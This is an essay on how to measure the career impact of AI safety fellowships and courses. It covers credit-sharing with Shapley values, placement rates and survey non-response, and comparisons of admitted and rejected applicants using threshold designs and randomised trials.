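Several programmes can also deserve credit for the same career. Bergal describes a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety group. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at one of the group's retreats, then applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood and stayed on. The student group and MATS could each reasonably claim full credit for his career, like the two groups that helped Sally in 80,000 Hours' example.

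One proposed solution to this double counting is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. To calculate it, one imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages those additions over every possible order. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

share of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B and i) − v(B)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, B is the set of contributors who joined before i, and v is the value that a set of contributors would achieve by themselves.

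Suppose programmes A and B both helped someone into a job, and that career counts as 1. The table shows the result if the person needed both programmes and the result if either would have been enough.

| | A, if both were needed | B, if both were needed | A, if either was enough | B, if either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds when A joins first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds when B joins first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
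| Shapley value (the average) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Counterfactual effect (loss if only this programme is removed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual effects add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, although each involves one career. The Shapley values always add up to 1. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) illustrates the second case with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Neither made a counterfactual difference, since the other would have invented it anyway, but it would be odd to conclude that calculus was nobody's achievement.

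The shares aren't always equal. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of a career in AI policy with no help, 30% with a university group alone, 50% with a fellowship alone and 90% with both. Removing the group would lower the chance from 90% by 40 percentage points, and removing the fellowship would lower it by 60. Those add up to 100, but the two programmes together raised the chance by only 80. The group adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The fellowship adds 40 or 60, so its value is 50, and the two shares add up to 80.

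### The case for sharing credit

Sempere argues that counterfactual impact can lead people to make worse choices, as well as to claim too much credit. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while projects Q and R each need $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both donors give to P, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would fail if either withdrew. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each can claim only 10, but the total benefit is 20 units instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for funding P and 10 for funding Q or R, so donors who maximise their Shapley values choose Q and R.

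Funders of training could make the same mistake. Two foundations might each choose to fund an essential part of one impressive fellowship because both could then claim credit for all of its graduates, even though two smaller, separate courses would have trained more people.

Sempere also points out that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, a contributor who never changes the result must get nothing, and a contributor's share for several separate pieces of work must equal the sum of their shares for each piece.

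These conditions don't determine who counts as a contributor, and that choice can change the shares a lot. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to be vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of these vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one-eleventh, at $2.20 each, for the same work. Career programmes raise similar questions. When someone in the 2020 survey credited 80,000 Hours' coaching, Rose split the credit equally between the organisation and the individual coach. Another analyst might reasonably have treated them as one contributor, or added the funder as a third.

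The rule also requires information that the surveys don't provide. With two programmes, an evaluator has to know what would have happened with both, with each alone and with neither. A typical respondent listed four influences, which makes 16 combinations, only one of which happened. Splitting the credit for a career equally between the four would be an accounting convention that stops the double counting without estimating what each one contributed.

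### What a funder needs to know

The main objection to Shapley values is that they measure how much credit a funder would deserve, while a funder choosing what to do next needs to know how much its decision would change. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't take it back. Alice's money would now add 15 units if she gave it to P and 10 if she gave it to Q. If she went by the earlier Shapley values of 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, she would choose Q and add five fewer units.

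A defender of Shapley values can answer that Bob's gift is no longer a choice and belongs in the background. Alice is then the only contributor and, as Sempere notes, a single contributor's Shapley value is the same as their counterfactual effect. This answer saves the rule, but Alice would have reached the same result by asking what her money would add. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to a related view about ethics in *What We Together Do* (1988), which withdrew his earlier claim that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, and defended judging acts one at a time.

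The counterfactual effect can still mislead a funder who considers programmes one at a time. Suppose two courses reach the same 40 people and either course alone could get all of them into relevant jobs. Closing one course would lose nothing, even though its Shapley value is 20 careers. But a funder who concluded that both courses were useless and closed both would lose all 40. If the participants had needed both courses, closing either would lose all 40, and the money spent on the other would be wasted. In each case, the funder can avoid the mistake by comparing all its available options, including closing both courses, and choosing the one with the best total result.

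Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes that appear together in the same careers, so it is well placed to treat them as one portfolio and ask what would happen if it removed or expanded a particular part. Shapley values are more useful when separate organisations report to separate donors and someone wants their claims to add up to the total impact. Sempere points out that even then, an organisation that switched to Shapley values while others kept reporting counterfactual impact would look less cost-effective than its rivals.

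Future surveys could be more useful to funders if they asked about specific combinations of influences, such as "Would you have this job if the student group had existed but MATS had not?" Answering this is harder than naming four influences, but the question matches a decision a funder might face.

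## Counting where programme participants end up

An evaluator can take a programme's list of participants and look up where each of them works. This count includes people who took the course but never reached an influential job, whom a survey of people in such jobs would miss. Jobs and publications are often public, so nobody has to remember what influenced them or guess what they would otherwise have done. A second person can check the result, and anyone with the list can repeat the count in later years to see who has stayed.

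Some evaluators of government training have excellent records. *Survey Non-Response Bias in the Evaluation of the Ready to Work Partnership* (Klerman and Herr, 2022) describes a US study that took earnings and employment from administrative data for essentially everyone in the sample. But payroll records don't show whether someone works on AI safety, so evaluators in this field rely on LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and lists of publications. These evaluators can easily miss people whose jobs leave little trace online, which may include some government jobs.

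### How a placement rate is built

A placement rate is the share of participants who hold a relevant position on a given date. The figures in BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* show how much this rate depends on whom the evaluator counts. BlueDot offered 342 people a place on the course, which taught alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Staff judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. About two years later, they checked each person's online presence, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

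That was 105 more than at the start. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. The course cost about £150,000, or about £440 a student.

| Whom to count | People | Share of 342 | Course cost per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
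| Everyone working on AI safety at follow-up | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| The increase since the start | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Those with no earlier interest in such a career | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The course looks six times as effective in the top row as in the bottom row. The top row is the ordinary placement rate, which includes people who were in the field before the course began. The bottom row comes closer to the course's counterfactual impact, but it depends on staff comparing old career plans with later ones. It also leaves out any benefit to the other 85 people, whom BlueDot believes it helped into good roles sooner.

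BlueDot divided by everyone it had offered a place, which is stricter than dividing by graduates, as many programmes do. If only 240 of the 342 people had finished the course, including all 123 who worked on AI safety, BlueDot could have reported a figure of 51% for its graduates.

The definition of relevant work can matter just as much. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, made up of 49% who had a job or internship in the area and 29% who were doing research independently. Independent researchers may do valuable work, but they don't hold a post in the organisations whose decisions the theory is about. The definition of a publication matters too. In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online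 forum.

In small groups, even minor rules about whom to count can change a result. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents (five of 72) were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful, and later corrected this to 1.4% (one person). Two of the five had not completed the programme by the cut-off date, and another two had answered the survey too late for the main analysis. Including the late pair would have given 4.1%. A reader worried that safety programmes supply staff to the race for more powerful AI might react quite differently to these three figures, even though they describe the same few people.

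### People who don't reply

Only 46% of MATS alumni answered the 2024 survey, so the 72 respondents came from a group of about 157. The share of all alumni who work on alignment is

share of all alumni = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the response rate, a is the share among respondents and b is the share among everyone else. MATS knew r and a but not b. The first term is 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If no non-respondent works on alignment, b is 0 and the share of all alumni is 36%. If every non-respondent does, b is 1 and the share is 90%.

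| Definition of relevant work | Among respondents | All alumni, if no non-respondent does it | All alumni, if every non-respondent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Job, internship or independent research | 78% | 36% | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%. If half of the non-respondents were working on alignment, the overall share would be 63%. The easiest way to narrow the range is to look up a random sample of the non-respondents. Even 30 of the 85 would give a usable estimate of b. MATS said after publishing the report that it was tracing every alumnus's employer separately, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public.

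Most programmes don't publish the figures needed for this calculation. An evaluator who audited 17 of them in 2026 found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Later that year, ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps in AI safety and was not in the audit, published an assessment that included its response rate and tried to extrapolate to people who had not answered. It also gave a full cost per outcome and chose its outcome measures after running the bootcamps but before surveying alumni.

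An adjustment like ML4Good's replaces the two extremes with a best guess about b. The guess could come, for example, from people who answered only after several reminders, if we assume they resemble those who never answered. This is more useful than silently assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents, but it can still be wrong. ML4Good had no comparison group and said it aimed to have one for its next cohort.

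### MATS's later figures

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it analysed by cohort. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS said it had had 446 fellows so far, so roughly 28% of them replied. MATS warned that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and advised treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

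The survey shows why the date of a count matters. Of the 73 respondents whose latest cohort was between the fourth and the seventh, 77% had published something since MATS. Of the 33 from the eighth, the newest in the survey, 36% had, but they had also had less time to publish. A fast-growing programme always has many recent participants, so its overall publication rate can fall even if each cohort does as well as the one before. Comparing every cohort at the same point, such as 18 months after it finished, would avoid this.

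The employment figures are harder to use because they don't reliably show how many alumni work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and how many work elsewhere. According to the breakdown by cohort, 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. At least 76% must then fall into both categories, so the two cannot be separate kinds of employer. MATS's written summary instead gives a range of 50% to over 80% for safety organisations.

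MATS said in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Another announcement for the same programme applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. The narrower version is more informative because it leaves out people who had barely finished. If the 80% comes from tracing every alumnus, it suggests that people who ignored the 2024 survey were doing about as well as those who answered. If it comes from another survey, non-response is still a problem. MATS was working on an updated impact analysis in 2026, which could resolve this question.

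### Three headline rates

Other programmes publish a single figure with little explanation. BlueDot now states that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it got the figure. Its study of the 2022 course was much clearer on all three points. That study's figure isn't comparable with the new one, because it counts people working on AI safety after about two years.

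LASR Labs, a research programme with cohorts of 12 to 16 people, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". Read literally, this counts anyone who has ever held such a job, including people who left after a few months. Because the rate does not fall when alumni leave the field, it is a poor guide to how many will be working in the field when they are needed. LASR has not published a report showing which jobs it counts or how many alumni it traced.

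The Talos Fellowship, which focuses on placing people in AI policy, at least gives the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni). It gave them in an appeal for donations and has published no impact report, so outsiders can't tell which positions counted or how long after the fellowship Talos checked. If five of the 58 held short internships and a stricter evaluator excluded them, the rate would drop to 64%.

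Some universities routinely offer more than this. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026) gives employment outcomes for one master's degree and states near the top that 150 students graduated and that the school knows the outcome for 33% of them. Prospective students can therefore see that the coverage is poor.

### An outside count of AI Safety Camp

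AI Safety Camp is a part-time, mostly online programme in which small teams work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many researchers the camp had brought into the field who would not otherwise have joined. They disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and that the organisers had been invited to comment before publication.

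Arb surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Because so few people answered, it also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI beforehand but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

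In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (17%) said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share is only 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin preferred the figure of 8 in 101 from the tracking and estimated 5–10%, with 70% probability.

They then divided the camp's proposed annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by the 5 to 10 new researchers they expected from 100 participants. Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher comes from pairing the low budget with 5 researchers and the high budget with 10. The full range from these figures is $6,000 ($60,000 ÷ 10) to $60,000 ($300,000 ÷ 5), and the other rates they considered give a much wider one.

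| How to identify a new researcher | Per 100 participants | Cost each on a $60,000 budget | Cost each on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the camp pivotal, with every non-respondent counted as a no | 1.6 | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| Plausibly changed direction, from tracking | 7.9 | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| First publication on AI after the camp, from tracking | 20.8 | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Holton and Yagudin calculated that a year of grant-funded training in AI safety cost about $53,000. On most of these estimates, the camp looks like good value by comparison, but they pointed out that the camp and the grants serve people at different stages and work best together.

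Holton and Yagudin's estimate assumes that more AI safety research is good, that the camp does no harm, and that established researchers get no lasting benefit from it. It also assumes that the conversion rate from three earlier camps will hold in much larger ones. It doesn't account for the quality of the research, which they thought too hard to judge.

The weakest point, which Holton and Yagudin raised themselves, is a selection effect, since the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Removing experienced researchers doesn't solve this, because a keen beginner with no publications would pass that filter. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find several clear cases of people who had changed direction. Tracking identified possible cases, but Holton and Yagudin still had to judge each one.

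A spokesman for MATS objected that a count of converts misses much of what a programme like MATS does. MATS believes a large part of its impact comes from helping people become competent researchers sooner, though many would have got there eventually. This is a fair criticism of any count taken on a single date. Suppose a fellow starts work in the field in 2024 and would otherwise have started in 2026. A count in 2027 would include them either way, so it would miss the two years gained. Recording when each person first took a relevant job would at least let evaluators compare how quickly participants and other people entered the field.

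### Towards a shared record

Each of these counts covers one programme and uses its own definitions. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay tried to cover nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Talos, by going through 647 profiles by hand. Preliminary results suggested that about 80% of these people were working in AI safety. When asked how he had defined this, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams.

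The larger problem is coverage, because Clay found people through LinkedIn and the dataset contains only those who mention their fellowship there. He estimates that this is between a third and a half of all alumni. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, less than half of the 446 that MATS reports. Someone who has left the field has less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile. By the same formula as for non-response, the true share working in AI safety could be from 40% to 90% if the dataset covers half of alumni, and from 27% to 93% if it covers a third.

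Clay's data are more informative about how people move between programmes. Of the 647 people, 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Adding up the placements of several programmes can count these people twice, which a shared record with one entry per person avoids.

Comparisons between programmes also depend on whether another fellowship counts as a placement, which a single programme can leave vague. At ERA, a research fellowship, 17 of 84 people (20%) went on to a further fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 (7%) at MATS. Counting fellowships as relevant positions would raise ERA's placement rate more than MATS's. Some of these people may be making steady progress into the field, while others may be moving between short-term positions because they can't find a job. An evaluator would have to follow them for longer to tell the difference.

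A dataset like this lists named people and their career histories, and most of those people never agreed to be in it. Their profiles may be public, but people who put their jobs on LinkedIn did not necessarily expect a stranger to record whether they had stayed in AI safety. To address this, Clay grants access one person at a time and asks anyone from outside the major AI safety organisations why they want the data. This protects people's privacy but makes the 80% figure harder for outsiders to check.

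Kairos, which supports AI safety training programmes, plans a different arrangement called Talent Commons. It describes this as a "consent-first database" for sharing information about programme participants and job applicants. Participants would know they were in it, and programmes could use common definitions from the start. But the two groups have different interests. Someone might be happy for a researcher to study their career but not want employers to see that three other organisations had rejected them. Kairos could address this by asking for consent to each use separately.

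Requiring consent could also recreate the bias of voluntary surveys that tracking was meant to avoid, because people whose careers have gone badly may be the most likely to refuse. Programmes could reduce this bias by asking for consent on the application form, before anyone knows how the applicant's career will turn out. They would also need to publish how many people refused.

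## Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones

Even a complete record of where a programme's participants work doesn't show where they would be working without the programme. Evaluators who favour comparison groups argue that most selective programmes could easily form one, because in every round these programmes reject people who wanted the same training at the same time and whose later careers are about as easy to look up.

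AI safety programmes have made almost no public use of rejected applicants as a comparison group. An evaluator audited 17 programmes in 2026 and checked what each had published.

| What the programme published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
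| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes and funders may know more than this. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the investigations. ML4Good also replied, but neither programme pointed to a published comparison group that the audit had missed.

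The auditor's main worry is selection. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. The survey is only weak evidence of this, since motivated people can still fail to find a mentor. Comparing participants with equally motivated applicants who were rejected would give much better evidence.

### Using the admission threshold

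The auditor proposes a regression discontinuity, a design that estimates a programme's effect by comparing people just above and just below an admission score. It has four steps:

1. The programme scores its applicants and admits those at or above a threshold.
2. Before anyone looks at outcomes, the evaluators publish a plan that fixes what they will measure, when, and how they will analyse it. The proposed main outcome is full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second outcome.
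3. Researchers look up the admitted applicants and the near-miss applicants, who scored just below the threshold. Whoever decides whether a job counts doesn't know which applicants the programme admitted.
4. The evaluators fit one line relating outcomes to scores below the threshold and another above it. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of admission.

Step 3 is harder than it sounds because many people list their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone other than the person judging the profile would have to remove that entry first.

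In its simplest form, the equation is

Y = a + τA + b(S − c) + dA(S − c) + e

Y is 1 if the applicant works in the field at 18 months and 0 if not. S is the applicant's score, c is the threshold, and A is 1 if the programme admitted the applicant and 0 if it rejected them. The slope below the threshold is b, and d is the change in slope above it. The expected outcome for a rejected applicant right at the threshold is a, and τ is the jump at the threshold that the evaluators want to estimate. Everything else that affects the outcome is in e.

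Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits those with 70 or more. The people it admits have an average score of 80, and 60% of them later work in the field. The people it rejects average 45, and 20% of them later work in the field. The difference is 40 percentage points, but within each group, the chance of working in the field rises by 0.8 percentage points with each extra point of score. The 35-point difference in average scores therefore accounts for 28 of the 40 percentage points (35 × 0.8). The remaining 12 are the jump at the threshold, from 40% to 52%. These numbers are invented, but any programme that selects well will have a similar problem if it compares everyone it admitted with everyone it rejected.

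The design assumes that, without the programme, average outcomes would have changed smoothly as scores crossed the threshold. Higher-scoring applicants can be more motivated, more experienced and better connected, as long as none of these traits jumps at exactly 70. Evaluators can check this only for traits they have recorded, such as age and earlier publications.

Some people turn down a place, and some rejected applicants get in later. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the threshold take part and 5% of those just below it do, so crossing the threshold raises participation by 75 percentage points. If outcomes jump by 12 points at the threshold, the estimated effect is 16 points (12 ÷ 0.75) for people who took part because they crossed it. This estimate applies only to borderline applicants. It can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but it is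 weak evidence of the programme's effect on the strongest participants, who may matter most.

Evaluators would also need permission to use the scores, because applicants supplied their information for admissions decisions, not for a study of their careers. The auditor recommends getting fresh consent from past applicants or documenting why the law allows the study without it. The evaluators should then replace names with codes and report no individual's results.

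### When the threshold is not a simple cut-off

A person who rates applicants for ML4Good objected to the auditor treating admission thresholds as arbitrary. A bootcamp with room for 25 people might admit only 15 of 100 applicants because the rest don't meet its standard. The cutoff then depends on merit rather than on the number of places.

The design can still be valid with a fixed standard, because the threshold need not be arbitrary as long as people just above it resemble people just below it. But reviewers who know the standard in advance may be tempted to adjust scores. If the threshold is 70 points, a reviewer who likes an applicant with 69 can add one more, and the people just above the threshold will then include the reviewers' favourites. If this happens often, there will be too few applicants at 69 and too many at 70, which evaluators can test for.

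A programme can also depart from its scores for good reasons. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* describes selection for a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety. The programme received more than 700 applications and expanded because so many were strong, but it still turned away some top candidates. The organisers gave priority to people they thought they could help more. This is sensible for a workshop, but if they used that judgement to choose between people with similar scores, the admitted and rejected groups would differ in how much the organisers thought they could help them, which affects the result.

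MATS has no single final score for its applicants. According to an unsigned analysis of its selection data from May 2026, about 2,200 people applied for that summer. Roughly the top 600 by a composite score reached the final stage, where each research stream ranked its own applicants. The streams made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

The threshold that let 600 people through would be almost useless for this comparison, because the streams hardly ever ranked anyone from the bottom tenth or so of those 600. Someone who barely passed was nearly as unlikely to become a fellow as someone who barely failed, so there is no jump in participation to study. An evaluator could instead compare the last people each stream made an offer to with the first people it passed over. That requires the streams' rankings, and the streams reviewed their own applicants in earlier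 rounds too. In a case like this, a programme would have to do more than pull its scores and look up the outcomes, which is all the auditor suggested it needs to do.

### How many people a test needs

Small groups differ by chance, so a study can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the smallest gap that meets both standards is about

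2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and p is the average share who work in the field. If p is 50% and each group has 60 people, the gap is just over 25 percentage points. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many people.

Regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison of averages, because it fits a line to each group and estimates the line's height at the cutoff. The cutoff is at the end of each line, where the estimate is least certain. If scores are spread evenly on both sides and the true relationship is a straight line, regression discontinuity needs four times as many people for the same precision.

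| People in each group | Smallest gap a simple comparison reliably detects | Smallest gap a regression discontinuity reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points | 51 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 600 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 2,400 | 4 points | 8 points |

The effects of these programmes could well be smaller than 25 points. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp turned 5–10% of its participants into new researchers. Even in a simple comparison, with a base rate near 50%, reliably detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 400 people in each group, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,600. The audit put cohorts at 60 people for MATS and 30 for ARENA, which trains people in technical AI safety skills. LASR Labs cohorts are smaller than either. A comparison using a single cohort could therefore detect only a very large effect.

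The auditor proposes pooling applicants across programmes. Evaluators would measure each applicant's distance from their own programme's threshold, put the distances on a common scale, and compare people only with others in the same round. They would also need to identify people who had applied to several programmes, to avoid counting one career as several. Weronika Żurek has estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026, which would be enough for a useful study if most of the programmes cooperated. However, the study would estimate only an average effect, and an average of 10 points could come from one programme with an effect of 20 points and another with none.

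If pooling fails, evaluators can still compare admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission. In the invented example, applicants who scored within ten points of the threshold might have an average score of 75 if admitted and 65 if rejected. Their outcomes would differ by 20 points, of which 12 come from the programme and 8 from the difference in scores. That gap is much closer to the programme's effect than the original 40-point gap. A narrower band would remove more of the bias but leave fewer people to compare.

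### What threshold studies have found elsewhere

Teach For America, a US organisation that recruits new graduates to teach for two years in low-income communities, has enough applicants to make this comparison well. In 2007 it began combining interview ratings into a single score that predicts how effective an applicant will be as a teacher. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) surveyed applicants on both sides of the acceptance threshold. One year after their service ended, participants were 43.3 percentage points more likely to work in education than they would otherwise have been.

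The threshold was unusually well protected from manipulation. Interviewers scored people months before the organisation knew how many places it had, so they couldn't raise a favourite's score just enough to clear it. Dobbie and Fryer also found no sign of a jump in the number of applicants at the threshold. The main weakness is that only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants responded. Response rates and recorded traits didn't jump at the threshold either, which is reassuring, but the people who responded could still differ in ways nobody recorded.

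An AI safety course is unlikely to have an effect as large as 43 points. Teach For America puts people into teaching jobs for two years, and many then stay in education. Dobbie and Fryer also believed that the vast majority of applicants would not have gone into teaching without it, whereas many applicants to AI safety fellowships are already trying to enter the field. The study still gives some support to the theory that placing people early has benefits later. For the 2003 to 2006 cohorts, Dobbie and Fryer used a different method, based on which combinations of ratings earned applicants a place at the time. They found that these older alumni were also more likely to work in education, which suggests that the effect on careers lasted for years.

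Teach For America's part-time tutoring fellowship, Ignite, is closer to a short course. *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) used the admission threshold to compare accepted and rejected applicants among roughly 6,000 who applied from 2021 to 2024. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to the organisation's main teaching programme from 6.7% to nearly 19%. The increase was 14 points among students who were not studying education, though this estimate was only weakly significant. There was little effect on education students. One would expect this pattern if a programme mainly changes the plans of people who weren't already heading into the field. An AI safety programme that admits only committed applicants may therefore be choosing the people whose careers it can change least.

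But applying to teach doesn't always lead to a teaching job, and these applications were to the organisation that had run the tutoring. Jung and colleagues couldn't rule out that people rejected as tutors went into teaching by another route. If many did, Ignite changed where people applied more than it changed how many became teachers. An AI safety programme that counted only jobs at its partner organisations would have the same problem.

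### What rejection does

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied the same reasoning to grants for early-career scientists. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports their finding that people just above the funding threshold later accumulated more than twice as much funding as people just below it. Winners had more resources for further applications, but part of the gap arose because losers stopped competing.

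If rejection discourages applicants, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of borderline applicants would enter AI safety if the fellowship didn't exist, admission raises this to 50%, and rejection lowers it to 35%. A threshold study would find a 15-point gap, but the fellowship raised the rate among the people it admitted by only 10 points. The other 5 points are harm to the people it rejected, which a funder should subtract from the programme's benefits instead of adding to them.

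Rejection can also help applicants. *Early-career setback and future career impact* gives reasons why an early failure might help, such as teaching lessons that are hard to learn otherwise or making people try harder. If near-miss applicants respond in this way, a threshold study will understate what the programme does for those it admits. Failure may also drive out less determined people, so those who remain look unusually successful. Evaluators can avoid this bias by following everyone the programme rejected, including those who left the field.

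The choice of outcome also matters. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed applicants to the UK's Medical Research Council from 2006 to 2016. Of the 859 who reached the final stage, 408 received an award. Winners later secured more research income, but overall they didn't publish more or receive more citations than similar applicants who had missed out. Winning was associated with more citations among women but not among men. An evaluator who looked only at later grants would have judged the awards a success and missed that they had no overall effect on published research. Similarly, a fellowship could help people get jobs without improving the work they do in them.

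Their method doesn't need a threshold, so it might suit a programme like MATS. It estimates each applicant's chance of winning from recorded traits such as age, past funding and publications. It then gives more weight to rejected applicants who resembled winners, until the groups match on those traits. It can't correct for anything the panel noticed but didn't record, such as an impressive interview.

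### Rejected applicants who train somewhere else

Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. This let them compare getting an award with getting none, but it also removed some of the most successful people from the rejected group.

Dropping rejected applicants who joined another fellowship can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a fellowship rejects 100 borderline applicants. Ten of them join another fellowship, and all ten later work in AI safety, as do 30 of the other 90. If 50% of admitted applicants work in the field, the fellowship's estimated effect is 10 percentage points when the evaluator keeps all 100 rejected applicants (50% against 40%), and about 17 when the evaluator drops the ten (50% against 33%).

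AI safety programmes would face this problem more often than the medical funder did. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends directing people who need more skills to a less advanced fellowship, and a fifth of the people in Clay's dataset had done at least two fellowships. Rejected applicants also reapply. Of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, 569 said they had applied to MATS before.

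It is safer to keep everyone in the group the first decision put them in, because the evaluator then doesn't select people by what happened later. The result shows how much admission to this programme adds to what applicants would do if rejected. That helps a funder decide whether to pay for one more place, but it can't show whether fellowships as a whole are worth funding. If two equally good fellowships each accepted the other's near misses, neither would show a jump in outcomes at its admission threshold, even if far fewer people would enter the field without the two fellowships.

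If the evaluators record when each person took their first relevant job, a threshold study can also show whether a programme gets people into the field sooner, which Kidd describes as the main purpose of MATS.

### Trials that choose people at random

Random assignment removes the need for assumptions about scores, because applicants get places by chance alone. Animal Advocacy Careers, which gives career advice to people who want to help animals, ran two such trials and published its plans for both in advance. One tested an advising call of about an hour, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, and the other a nine-week online course.

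| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited at random | 68 | 161 |
| Took up the offer | 62 had a call | 120 finished at least a tenth of the course; 42 finished it all |

The charity surveyed both groups six months after they applied. People invited to a call reported more career-related actions than people who weren't, and about one in ten more said they had secured a new role that could help them do good for animals. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans. These comparisons included everyone invited who gave usable answers, even if they hadn't finished the course or had a call, so the results don't depend on who was keen enough to follow through.

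More people dropped out of the survey among those refused the service. The people who still answered were no longer a random sample, so the trial lost some of its original advantage. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The trials are weak evidence that both services help.

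David Reinstein, who gave feedback on the study, pointed out that researchers can calculate limits on the error caused by uneven drop-out. Suppose a trial invites 100 people and refuses 100. Of the invited, 80 answer and 40 of them (50%) have a new job. Of the refused, 60 answer and 24 (40%) have one. To make the response rates equal, the evaluator removes 20 of the invited people who answered. If all 20 had new jobs, the invited group's rate drops to 33%. If none did, it rises to 67%. The effect could therefore be anything from minus 7 to plus 27 percentage points, assuming an invitation never makes anyone less likely to answer.

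Looking people up can avoid the problem. Animal Advocacy Careers also compared LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after people applied and thought the results were promising, although the follow-up was short and judging the roles was subjective. Future trials could follow people for longer and use raters who don't know who received the service.

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia, along with non-attendees from the organisers' mailing list and elsewhere. They asked both groups the same questions before the conference and six months later, then subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees. This removes fixed differences between the groups. But attendance wasn't randomly assigned, and the estimate would be wrong if the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the conference.

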